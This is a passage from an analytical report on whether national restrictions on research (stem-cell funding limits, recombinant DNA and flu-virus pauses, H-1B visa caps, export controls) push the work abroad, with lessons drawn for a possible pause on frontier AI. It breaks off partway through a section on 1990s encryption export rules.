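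Japan is on the restrictive list here, but Furman and colleagues, and Moon and Cho, count it as permissive. Moving it changes little. Without Japan, the restrictive countries have about 7% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 19% and 15% in the other two fields. A more serious weakness is that the comparison has no data from before the restrictions. Vakili and colleagues also classify countries partly by prevailing cultural norms, and scientists in a country where the public dislikes embryo research might have done less of it even without a law.

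The shares also cannot show whether the missing work moved. Suppose the restrictive countries would otherwise have published 28% of the field's papers, as in other stem-cell research. The world lost about 440 papers if nobody else took up their work, and none if others took up all of it, in which case about 310 papers moved. Either way, the restrictive countries' share would be 11%, as long as the extra papers were spread among other countries in proportion to their size.

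German scientists partly got around their country's restrictions by joining derivation projects in other countries. According to Moon and Cho, this is why Germany had about as many derivation papers as Sweden, which had a permissive policy.

Restrictions elsewhere also inflate the US share, because every other country's share rises when Germany and Japan publish little. Among the United States and the flexible countries alone, the US share was 39% for embryonic stem cells, 40% for other stem cells and 48% for RNA interference. Comparing embryonic stem cells with other stem cells still shows almost no US loss, but comparing them with RNA interference shows a substantial one. That loss does not appear in the original figures, where the US share is 34% for both embryonic stem cells and RNA interference.

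### Company research

Publication counts leave out most of what companies do. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, tracked 521 cell-therapy projects that companies around the world moved into trials, including early laboratory testing. In 2002, US companies started 26 projects and foreign companies started five. In 2005, US companies started ten and foreign companies started 24. By 2006, US companies were again starting more projects than foreign companies.

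The funding limit is unlikely to have cut US projects across the whole industry by more than half, because it applied to only a small part of the science. Cell therapy includes treatments made from adult cells, which the rule did not restrict, and work on human embryonic stem cells received only about a tenth of NIH stem-cell funding even in 2012. The fall of 16 US projects and the rise of 19 foreign projects therefore should not be read as a leakage rate above 1. Huang and Jong compare companies at home and abroad but have no control industry, and the result depends heavily on which two years are compared.

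They also conclude that the damage was concentrated in the United States and that spillover to other countries was limited. They mean that the US rule did not hurt companies abroad. This finding doesn't show how much work those companies gained, so it isn't evidence of low leakage.

Their other evidence rests on small numbers. The number of cell-therapy deals that companies made with US universities rose from about ten in 1998–2000 to eleven in 2001–2003, though their share of all such deals fell from 15.8% to 10.3% because the total grew. Of the projects that US companies launched in 2001–2003, 92% eventually failed, compared with 85% of foreign ones, but with 52 US projects the difference is about four failures. Patents may be a better guide to commercial research. *Freeze! You Are Under a Ban* (FatStarfish, 2023), an undergraduate thesis published under a pen name, found that US patents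 on these cells fell relative to patents on RNA interference.

### What it would take to measure leakage

None of these studies identifies a leakage rate. That would require separate estimates of how much research fell at home and how much it rose abroad, each compared with a field that the rule did not affect. Furman and colleagues come closest, but their estimate for research abroad is too imprecise.

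Löser and colleagues maintain a database of nearly 1,600 human embryonic stem-cell lines and the experiments that used them. A researcher could use it to count how many lines laboratories in each country derived each year, and how often US scientists worked with lines from abroad. These counts would measure the activity the rule discouraged without relying on citations. Dividing the work in joint papers by which country's scientists did each step would prevent the same work from counting as both US and foreign output.

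Separating relocation from substitution would require data on individual scientists' careers and grants. Huang and Jong cite research by Aaron Levine, a specialist in stem-cell policy, showing that some stem-cell scientists moved to states and countries with better funding. Vakili and colleagues report evidence of substitution from Dominique McMahon's interviews with people in stem-cell research in China, India and Brazil. Several in each country said that US reluctance had made the field a good one to enter. Neither source gives the number of papers that resulted.

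The United Kingdom, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for stem-cell research in these years. Some would have done so whatever Bush decided, and a leakage rate should include only the support added because of his decision. Separating the two is the hardest part of the estimate, but budget documents and interviews with officials might show which programmes were already planned in 2000.

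Even with perfect records, there would be almost no earlier trend to compare with, because scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, less than three years before the rule. Any estimate of the rule's effect would therefore depend heavily on the field chosen for comparison.

A new restriction is unlikely to provide a better test. In January 2026 the NIH stopped approving additional embryonic stem-cell lines for federal funding while it reviews whether other cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). Scientists can still use the 503 lines already approved, and the last approval was in December 2023, so few projects should be affected soon. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that scientific societies warned the pause could disrupt treatments under development. The NIH does not appear to have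 announced a decision as of early December.

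## Pauses that scientists agreed across borders: recombinant DNA and flu viruses

The 2001 limit on stem-cell funding was one government's decision, and scientists in other countries could ignore it. Researchers have twice tried a temporary halt that laboratories in several countries agreed to. If everyone who can do the work joins, leakage should be close to zero while the agreement lasts, because nobody abroad is left to take over the work. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources, in 1974, and flu researchers agreed to a pause in 2012. Both pauses seem to have held, the first for seven months and the second for a year.

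### The pause of 1974

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked at universities near San Francisco, spliced DNA together and got bacteria to copy the result. Some colleagues worried that the technique might give a common gut bacterium a gene that made it dangerous. At the request of the US National Academy of Sciences, Paul Berg of Stanford University assembled a committee of leading molecular biologists. *Science* and *Nature* published the committee's letter in July 1974.

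According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the committee asked scientists "throughout the world" to voluntarily put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that linked animal viruses to DNA that could enter bacteria. It asked them to think carefully before using other animal DNA, but they could go ahead. Most gene splicing could continue. Berg told Discover that putting the bacterium's own genes back into it was something "you can do in your kitchen sink". The committee also called for NIH guidelines and an international meeting on the hazards.

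*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, says there are no known violations of the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so a scientist could have secretly done a forbidden experiment. But the field was small and competitive, and rivals would probably have noticed a paper that depended on such an experiment.

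European scientists heard about the plan before the letter came out. Daniel Nathans, a member of Berg's committee, described it at a workshop in Ghent, Belgium, in May 1974, and the audience generally agreed, though some were suspicious. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zurich, recalled a colleague's fear that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their early results while the moratorium stopped everyone else from taking up the technique. There is no sign that they did this. Still, scientists in a country that is behind have reason to be wary of a pause proposed by scientists in the leading country.

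### Asilomar and the US guidelines

The international meeting was held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 people attended, including 35 scientists from Europe. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the apparent risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. On the day the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the participants' draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

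The complete halt therefore lasted about seven months. Some accounts date the end of the moratorium to June 1976, when the NIH issued its full guidelines, because researchers held back from the riskiest experiments until then.

Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, released the guidelines on 23 June, only 16 months after the Asilomar meeting. He did not wait for an environmental review, although the NIH knew that this could expose it to a charge of breaking US environmental law. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he explains that the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold" on scientists and that some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. His account is the best evidence that voluntary restraint was weakening, though he was defending a decision to replace it.

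The guidelines applied to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Companies could legally ignore them. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research, but none passed.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, banned the higher-risk experiments after public hearings in the summer of 1976. The hearings drew television crews, according to Distillations, a history of science podcast. The city council lifted the ban in February 1977 and allowed the experiments under local safety rules.

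At least one scientist left because of the city ban. Lydia Villa-Komaroff was just starting as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and ASCB's *Lydia Villa-Komaroff Learned in the Lab* recounts that the ban forced her to move to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, New York, for a year. Her experiments there failed one after another. A city ban is easy to escape, since a researcher can work a few hours' drive away and keep the same employer, funder and language. But she still lost a year, and counting the scientists who moved would not measure that loss.

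### The race for human insulin

By 1978 the main goal was to make human insulin. People with diabetes were injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and bacteria with a working human gene could make the human hormone in almost unlimited amounts. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, described three competing teams.

| Team | Gene it worked with | Result by autumn 1978 |
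|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Natural rat gene | Copied the gene in bacteria in 1977, but the bacteria did not make insulin |
| Harvard, under Walter Gilbert | Natural rat gene, then natural human gene | Bacteria made rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, in July 1978; the human attempt failed |
| Genentech, a new company, and the City of Hope hospital | Synthetic human gene | Bacteria made the two halves of human insulin, which the team joined; announced on 6 September 1978 |

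The NIH guidelines restricted Gilbert's team more than Genentech's. To work with the natural human gene, Gilbert needed a laboratory of the highest containment grade, P4, where staff change all their clothes and shower on the way in and out. Such laboratories were very hard to find. Genentech's partners at City of Hope had built their gene from chemicals. Its DNA sequence differed from the natural one but coded for the same protein. The rules did not count this as human DNA, so Genentech's scientists could work in an ordinary laboratory.

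In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls flying to England with students, postdocs and "a laboratory in a kit" to use the P4 rooms at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. They worked there for a month, but back home they found that they had isolated the rat insulin gene they had started with. The glass plates they had brought from Harvard still carried traces of rat DNA from earlier experiments, he explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*.

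*Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) attributed the team's trip to less stringent British regulations, but Gilbert said he needed access to a P4 laboratory. Gilbert's account seems more likely, because the 1976 British code had stricter physical containment standards than the American one, and a team escaping strict containment would hardly have chosen a laboratory with gas masks and an alarm. The team moved the work abroad to comply with the US rule, not to avoid it.

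Nobody can say who would have won the race under looser guidelines. The contamination came from Harvard's own glassware and could have ruined the experiment in Massachusetts too. Gilbert was also hoping the bacteria would export and process the protein themselves, which turned out to be very hard. But a team at home could have cleaned the plates and started again within days, whereas Gilbert's had to plan another trip for January.

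Genentech's bacteria made barely detectable amounts, and Gilbert called the method inefficient. But the company signed a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly soon after its announcement, and US regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982. Genentech did this work in California with a method that avoided the restriction on natural human DNA, and the guidelines had little effect on companies. Because the work did not move abroad, the leakage rate would not include it.

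### Rules that followed researchers, and rules that gave way

Both known breaches of the guidelines happened after the pause had ended. In early 1977, researchers at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan calls this an inadvertent mistake about the paperwork. The researchers destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but they did not mention the breach at their press conference in May, and it became public only in September.

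In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The guidelines covered molecules made with US federal money wherever researchers used them, and Cline's university had agreed to follow US rules on human subjects abroad too. Cline resigned as head of department and lost several grants before they were due to end. For three years, reviewers of his new applications for related work saw the report on the case. A rule attached to a grant or an employer can apply to a researcher who leaves the country for one experiment, but it would not have stopped an Israeli or Italian doctor using local money.

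Competition between countries mostly affected the rules themselves. In February 1976 the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, recommended that western European countries other than Britain adopt the NIH guidelines, but regarded them as the strictest rules that could be necessary. By late 1977 its advisers and the French authorities had approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, one grade below what the NIH required. Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the Swedish virologist Lennart Philipson carried it out. This is a clear case of scientists abroad doing what Americans could not yet do, but it is only one experiment.

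EMBO's John Tooze argued for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States. In January 1978 US and European virologists met at Ascot, in England, and concluded that copying virus DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH put most of their recommendations into revised guidelines, which took effect on 2 January 1979. EMBO then pressed European governments to loosen their rules to match, because stricter ones would put their biologists "at a disadvantage".

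Governments relaxed the rules partly from fear of falling behind and partly because specialists in infectious disease had become confident that the weakened laboratory bacterium could not start an epidemic. Fredrickson thought the original authors should have consulted these specialists. The two causes are hard to separate, since the people who presented the safety evidence also wanted to do the experiments. Very little research had moved abroad by the time governments relaxed the rules.

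### Two flu papers and a Dutch export licence

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each finished a study of how H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, might become able to spread among mammals. The NIH helped fund both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

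On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board's advice was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if officials found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them. No workable system emerged. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* on 22 June, about four and six months after the December announcement.

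The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier's paper than the American board did. It insisted that sending the manuscript to a journal in the United States was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules, so Fouchier needed a licence. He objected, applied anyway, and got the licence in late April. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court, and in September 2013 Dutch judges held that it was lawful and that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover the paper. An appeal court set their ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the paper had needed a licence.

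The case is unusual because a government with no role in running the journal controlled an unpublished paper through its author. US export rules generally exempt such manuscripts, so a European government might have an easier legal route than the US government to hold back a dangerous AI paper, at least when the authors live in its territory and ask permission first. Fouchier had already described the findings, though not in full detail, at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before the licence dispute.

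### The flu researchers' pause, 2012 to 2013

On 20 January 2012, during the dispute over the papers, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Fouchier and Kawaoka were among them, and others worked in Britain, Canada, China, Germany, Italy and Japan. They would continue to monitor the virus in nature and to study vaccines. The pause was to last 60 days, to give governments and scientists time to discuss the risks in public.

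The pause lasted just over a year. On 23 January 2013 the researchers ended it, but only in countries that had decided on conditions for the work. They wrote that scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, should wait. The US health department published its criteria for funding such research the following month.

For those few weeks, a laboratory with European funding could legitimately start work before one with American funding, even in the same city. This was the episode's closest thing to a test of leakage, but it was far too short for any effect to appear in publication records. It does show how a joint pause can become a national one if governments don't finish their rules at the same time.

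### The US funding pause of 2014 and the 2025 order

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes, including anthrax and H5N1. On 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. The NIH told scientists to stop about twenty projects and later exempted around half of them, which suggests that the original definition covered work officials did not consider especially dangerous.

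This pause had no set end date and lasted more than three years, until 19 December 2017. The health department replaced it with a special review for proposals involving enhanced viruses that might cause a pandemic. In early 2019 it became public that the reviewers had approved projects by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, the two teams at the centre of the dispute. Neither team had relocated to escape the restrictions; Kawaoka's was still in Madison and Fouchier's was still in Rotterdam. They had waited or worked on other questions, and they still wanted US money.

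A broader US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace it and, until the replacement was ready, to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. Trump also ordered an immediate end to federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June, and news reports that summer said the agency had flagged around forty. The White House missed its early September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy.

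The order also called for a strategy to deal with research done without federal funding, which funding rules such as the stem-cell limit don't cover. Ending grants to foreign laboratories prevents one form of relocation, in which an American institution passes risky work to a partner overseas, but it doesn't affect foreign teams that never needed American funds.

### Allegations and missing measurements

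Critics of the 2014 pause have alleged that it pushed risky virus research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. They point mainly to an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that shared the money with the institute. The NIH awarded that grant in the spring of 2014, months before the pause, so the pause can't have prompted it.

The timing doesn't show whether some of the later work should have stopped. NIH officials asked EcoHealth about this in 2016 and decided that the planned experiments fell outside the pause, a judgement that critics still dispute. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report one result promptly. Both issues concern how well officials enforced a rule on money they controlled. Whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident is a separate, unresolved question, and answering it would not show what share of research moved abroad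 because of the pause.

No published study appears to have measured how the flu pauses changed where scientists did this work. Measuring this would be difficult. If each of twenty halted projects normally produced two papers a year, the funding pause could remove at most 40 papers a year from a flu literature of several thousand. Researchers also disagree about which papers belong in the restricted category, and a laboratory can keep operating by switching to a related question that the rules allow.

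Recombinant DNA research, like stem cell research, has almost no earlier trend to compare with, because the technique was about a year old when the 1974 letter came out. The evidence of movement is a handful of cases: Villa-Komaroff's year on Long Island, Gilbert's month in England, Cline's two patients and the Paris experiment. These cases show that restrictions can move research, but not what share of it moved, because nobody counted the experiments that scientists delayed or dropped.

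### Why the pauses held, and why they ended

In 1974 and 2012, the people who could do the restricted work were few enough to know one another. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from continuing gene splicing, signed the 1974 letter. Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the 2012 letter. A newcomer who broke the pause would have faced reviewers, editors and grant committees drawn from the same small group, so an advantage gained in secret would have been hard to use.

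| Restriction | Who stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Laboratories worldwide, by agreement | 7 months | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar |
| Cambridge ban, 1976–77 | Laboratories in one city, by law | 7 months | Local safety rules |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Leading flu laboratories, by agreement | 12 months | National rules, at different dates |
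| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Projects with federal money | 38 months | Case-by-case review |

Both agreements were also narrow, so researchers could do other useful work while they waited. The pauses were meant to be short, too. A scientist who expects a halt to end in a few months has little reason to move a family and a laboratory to another country, and a rival who breaks it gains only a few months' lead. The 1974 letter set no end date, but Berg's committee promised a meeting in it and held one within seven months. The flu researchers planned a 60-day pause, which lasted about six times as long without an open revolt. That is encouraging for voluntary pauses, although most of the signatories depended on public money and had governments watching them.

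No scientist broke these agreements by moving the work to another country. Scientists started the pauses to get rules they could accept, and ended them once they had such rules. If Asilomar had produced no agreement, the 1974 pause would probably have weakened quickly, since Fredrickson soon saw the later promises weakening. By then, more laboratories had learned the technique, and the first companies had been founded to exploit it.

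Money changed the incentives most. In 1974, a scientist who ran a forbidden experiment could expect only a paper that colleagues would condemn. By 1978, the reward for gene splicing was a contract with Eli Lilly, and Genentech's survival depended on beating its rivals to it. Frontier AI developers are about as few as the gene-splicing laboratories of 1974, but commercially they are much closer to Genentech in 1978, and some are in countries whose governments want them to win.

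## US visa limits and where the research jobs went

Visa limits can move research abroad even when the research itself is legal. A company that cannot bring a scientist into the country may hire that person, or someone else, in a foreign office. The evidence on this from the United States is unusually good because the country has sometimes allocated a common work visa by lottery.

### The H-1B visa and its lottery

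The H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreigner for a job that normally requires a degree. The employer applies for the visa, which lasts three years, and can renew it once. Companies typically use it to hire foreign students from US universities.

Congress caps the number of new visas that companies can get each year. The cap was 65,000 for most of the 1990s. Congress then raised it to 195,000, which companies never used up, and let it fall back to 65,000 in fiscal 2004. Even with an extra 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, companies wanted more visas than they could get. Universities and nonprofits are exempt, so the cap limits company research much more than academic research.

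In April 2007 and April 2008, so many visa petitions arrived within days that the immigration service chose among them by computerised lottery. By chance, some companies lost most of the workers they had asked for and others lost few. This is close to a randomised experiment, which researchers almost never get when they study a restriction on science.

### What the companies did

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), the economist Britta Glennon linked three sets of records. Confidential government surveys recorded how many people 2,263 US multinationals employed in each foreign country between 1994 and 2014. The applications employers must file with the Labor Department before requesting a visa showed how many foreign workers each company wanted, and the immigration service's decisions showed how many each company got. US multinationals do 80% of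 the research and development in the United States, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

Glennon first used the 2004 cut in the visa cap, measuring each company's dependence on the visa by dividing its applications by its US workforce in 2001, when the cap was not yet a constraint. After the cut, foreign employment grew 27% more at highly dependent companies than at companies that had filed no applications. The two groups had followed similar paths until then. The response came from the heaviest users, those with at least 1.6 applications per 100 US employees. A possible flaw is that the technology bust of the early 2000s may have hit the same companies.

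The lottery gets round that problem. Glennon estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

growth in foreign employment = β × (visas wanted − visas received) ÷ US employment + controls

The controls include the number of applications and the trends in each industry and country. On average, companies won 46% of their petitions in 2007 and 53% in 2008. A shortfall equal to 1% of a company's US workforce raised the growth of its foreign employment by 12 to 16%. Glennon calculates that this amounts to about 0.42 jobs abroad for every H-1B position that a company could not fill.

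Suppose a company wants to hire ten foreign workers but gets only five visas. It would add about two people abroad. Glennon found no effect on companies' other US hiring, so the company would grow by about seven people instead of ten.

The true figure may be higher because the estimate leaves out offices that companies opened in new countries and start-ups that planned from the beginning to hire abroad. Some companies also file more applications than they intend to use, which exaggerates the shortfall and so probably lowers the ratio. Even so, Glennon thinks the average is unlikely to be close to one.

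The most international companies, those operating in at least 15 countries, added 0.93 jobs abroad per refused visa. They already had foreign offices and managers used to running research at a distance. Younger AI companies with only a few foreign offices would presumably add about as many jobs abroad per refused visa as the average company, or fewer.

Canada, India and China gained the most. Workers from India and China accounted for 85% of H-1B petitions, so companies could hire from much the same pool in those two countries. Canada borders the United States and has looser immigration rules, and Glennon suggests that companies often employed the same foreigners there that they had wanted in the United States. The effect is smaller without these three countries, but it doesn't disappear.

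### Jobs and discoveries

Glennon's ratio resembles a leakage rate because it divides the jobs added abroad by the jobs lost at home. Companies didn't hire other people in the United States when visas were refused, so each refusal counts as one job lost. On this reading, leakage was 42% for the average multinational and 93% for the most international ones.

But the number of jobs abroad does not measure the discoveries made there. At offices that already existed, the extra jobs after 2004 were all in research and development, which gives some support for using jobs as a guide to research. However, the surveys separate out research jobs only every five years. Glennon also cites evidence that immigrants are often less innovative outside the United States than inside it. If so, leakage of research results was lower than leakage of jobs.

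The ratio also covers only the company that lost the visa. The refused worker might have joined a foreign competitor, which would add to leakage, or a US university, which is exempt from the cap. A visa that one company lost in the lottery went to another, so the country as a whole lost nothing. The lottery therefore shows only how individual companies respond to losing a worker.

A moratorium would pressure companies differently than visa limits do. A company short of one engineer can continue the project at home, so it may have little reason to hire a replacement in Toronto. If the project became illegal at home, the company would have to move it or drop it, which might push leakage above Glennon's figures. However, moving a whole team is harder than adding an employee to an existing office, and a team that trains large models would also need advanced chips.

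### Scientists of Chinese descent

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to focus on academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. The initiative did not make any field of research illegal, but the department openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged some two dozen. Most of the cases failed, and the department closed the programme in early 2022, according to Physics World.

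*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to identify authors with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, reports 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48% (about 430 people) to 67% (about 1,760), while departures to other countries rose from about 470 to 860.

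The most quoted result is a 75% rise in departures after the initiative began. Chemistry World, quoting the study's supplement, reports that the departure rate was 75% higher in the last three years. If that means the change from 2018 to 2021, there were about 1,500 departures in 2018. Departures had been growing by 6.6% a year since 2010, and at that pace they would have reached about 1,800 in 2021. The actual figure was about 45% above that trend, which is a better estimate of the extra departures than 75%. Even the 45% includes people drawn by China's growing research budgets, and the count isn't adjusted for growth in the number of Chinese scientists in the United States.

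Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, and 61% had thought about leaving. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers warn that the results probably exaggerate the initiative's effect. Relative to the whole group, very few had left.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) use a stronger design in *Building a Wall Around Science*, comparing ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after relations between the two countries worsened. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States produced 8 to 11% less, and their exit rate rose by 10%. Researchers in China had no such decline in output. Ethnically Chinese students also became 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Flynn and colleagues attribute the pattern to perceived hostility because changes in formal policy could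 not explain it.

Researchers born in China contributed to 27% of US papers in 2018, according to *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*. If all of them lost 8 to 11% of their output, US output would fall by roughly 2 to 3%. This estimate is rough because colleagues would finish some of the papers anyway. The leakage rate can't be calculated because China's gain is unknown.

The number of scientists returning to China from all countries has kept growing, from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars reported in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Returnees from the United States increasingly came from the stronger half of researchers, but Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* attributes almost all of that shift to chemistry.

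### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants, and universities abroad have recruited scientists who lost funding or feared losing it. Nobody has a national count of the departures, according to *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump’s funding cuts*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times.

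Some of the cases are plainly relocations. Halley Froehlich, who studies how seafood species respond to climate change, moved that research from the University of California, Santa Barbara, to Helsinki, with about $3 million in Finnish funding over five years. James Letts and Maria Maldonado, married biologists, moved from California to Monash University in Australia after stalled funding forced them to lay off a colleague. Omar Yaghi, a winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Berkeley to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

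The statistics behind these stories are weaker. More than half of US states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, but a state counts even if it lost only one. Early-career biomedical scientists were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay than they recalled being six months earlier, but their recollections may have exaggerated the change. Physics graduates of US doctoral programmes left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. This is the best of the three figures because it records what people did, but it doesn't distinguish foreign graduates who could not get a visa from Americans who gave up on US science.

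ICAS, a think tank in Washington, lists 50 scholars in tenure-track posts who left in the first half of 2025. This count can't be compared with the 2,621 departures of 2021 because it covers only half a year and leaves out students, postdocs and company scientists.

The largest loss may be people who never start a doctorate. Major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than the year before. Some of the rejected students will study in Canada or Europe. Others will take different jobs, and the research they would have done won't happen or appear in foreign universities' recruitment announcements.

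### AI researchers

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their visible output, such as papers, datasets and models.

The figure measures net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so it could fall because fewer people came or because more left. US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025, still positive. Working back from the percentages gives about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. Net inflow therefore rose after 2017, and all of the decline came after 2022.

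These figures are 12-month rolling averages. If they count people per month, the United States gained about 300 people in 2025 and 3,900 a year at the peak, so even the record inflow added less than 2% a year to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already there. Recent moves may also be missing, since Zeki might not record a move until the person publishes from a new address.

The lack of data on China is a more serious gap. Zeki identifies talent outside China, and the 2025 net flows of the 21 countries in the charts add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if the data covered only moves among those countries. A researcher who left California for Beijing, or who stayed in Beijing instead of coming to California, would apparently not affect the US figure.

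The missing arrivals do not seem to have gone to other rich countries either. Britain's net gain in 2025 was 5.2 and Saudi Arabia's 3.1, while Canada and Germany lost people. India is the only country besides the United States whose chart has a scale in the hundreds, so Indians probably made up much of the earlier inflow and are now staying at home. Some of them may work for the Indian offices of US companies, as Glennon's results suggest. Others may work for Indian companies or have left AI research. The smaller inflow could result from any of these, so it does not show that work moved.

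Two studies follow Chinese-trained researchers directly. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) started from a random sample of papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the researchers who wrote them, 100 had first degrees from China and were working or studying at US institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The study also seems to classify institutions by their headquarters, so it would count a researcher who moved to a US company's laboratory abroad as having stayed, and would miss the kind of move Glennon found.

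Few researchers left the United States, but their departures mattered. Yang Zhilin returned to China after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The Hoover Institution study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) gives a very different impression. It covers 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. But researchers who had settled in the United States were unlikely to be writing papers for DeepSeek, so returnees are bound to be overrepresented in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who had gone home before 2019.

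Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best students now stay in China for graduate school. Neither US visa policy nor a US moratorium would have much direct control over these researchers. If they took up work that American laboratories had to drop, that would be substitution, with no researchers changing countries.

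## US export controls on encryption and on two AI models

Export controls on software leave research at home legal, but critics object that foreign customers will buy from suppliers abroad instead and build up a rival industry there. The United States faced this objection to its controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and again when it closed two AI models to foreigners for 18 days in June 2026. In both cases, the alternatives available to foreigners are well documented, but there is much less evidence on whether the controls led foreigners to use them.

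### What the encryption controls forbade

For most of the 1990s, a US company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The State Department handled these licences under the rules for weapons until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved licensing of commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department. Inside the United States, anyone could use encryption of any strength.

The strength of a cipher depends largely on the length of its key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys had 40 bits or fewer. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) had 56-bit keys, with 65,536 times as many possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try every 56-bit key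 in about nine days. The same machine would have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

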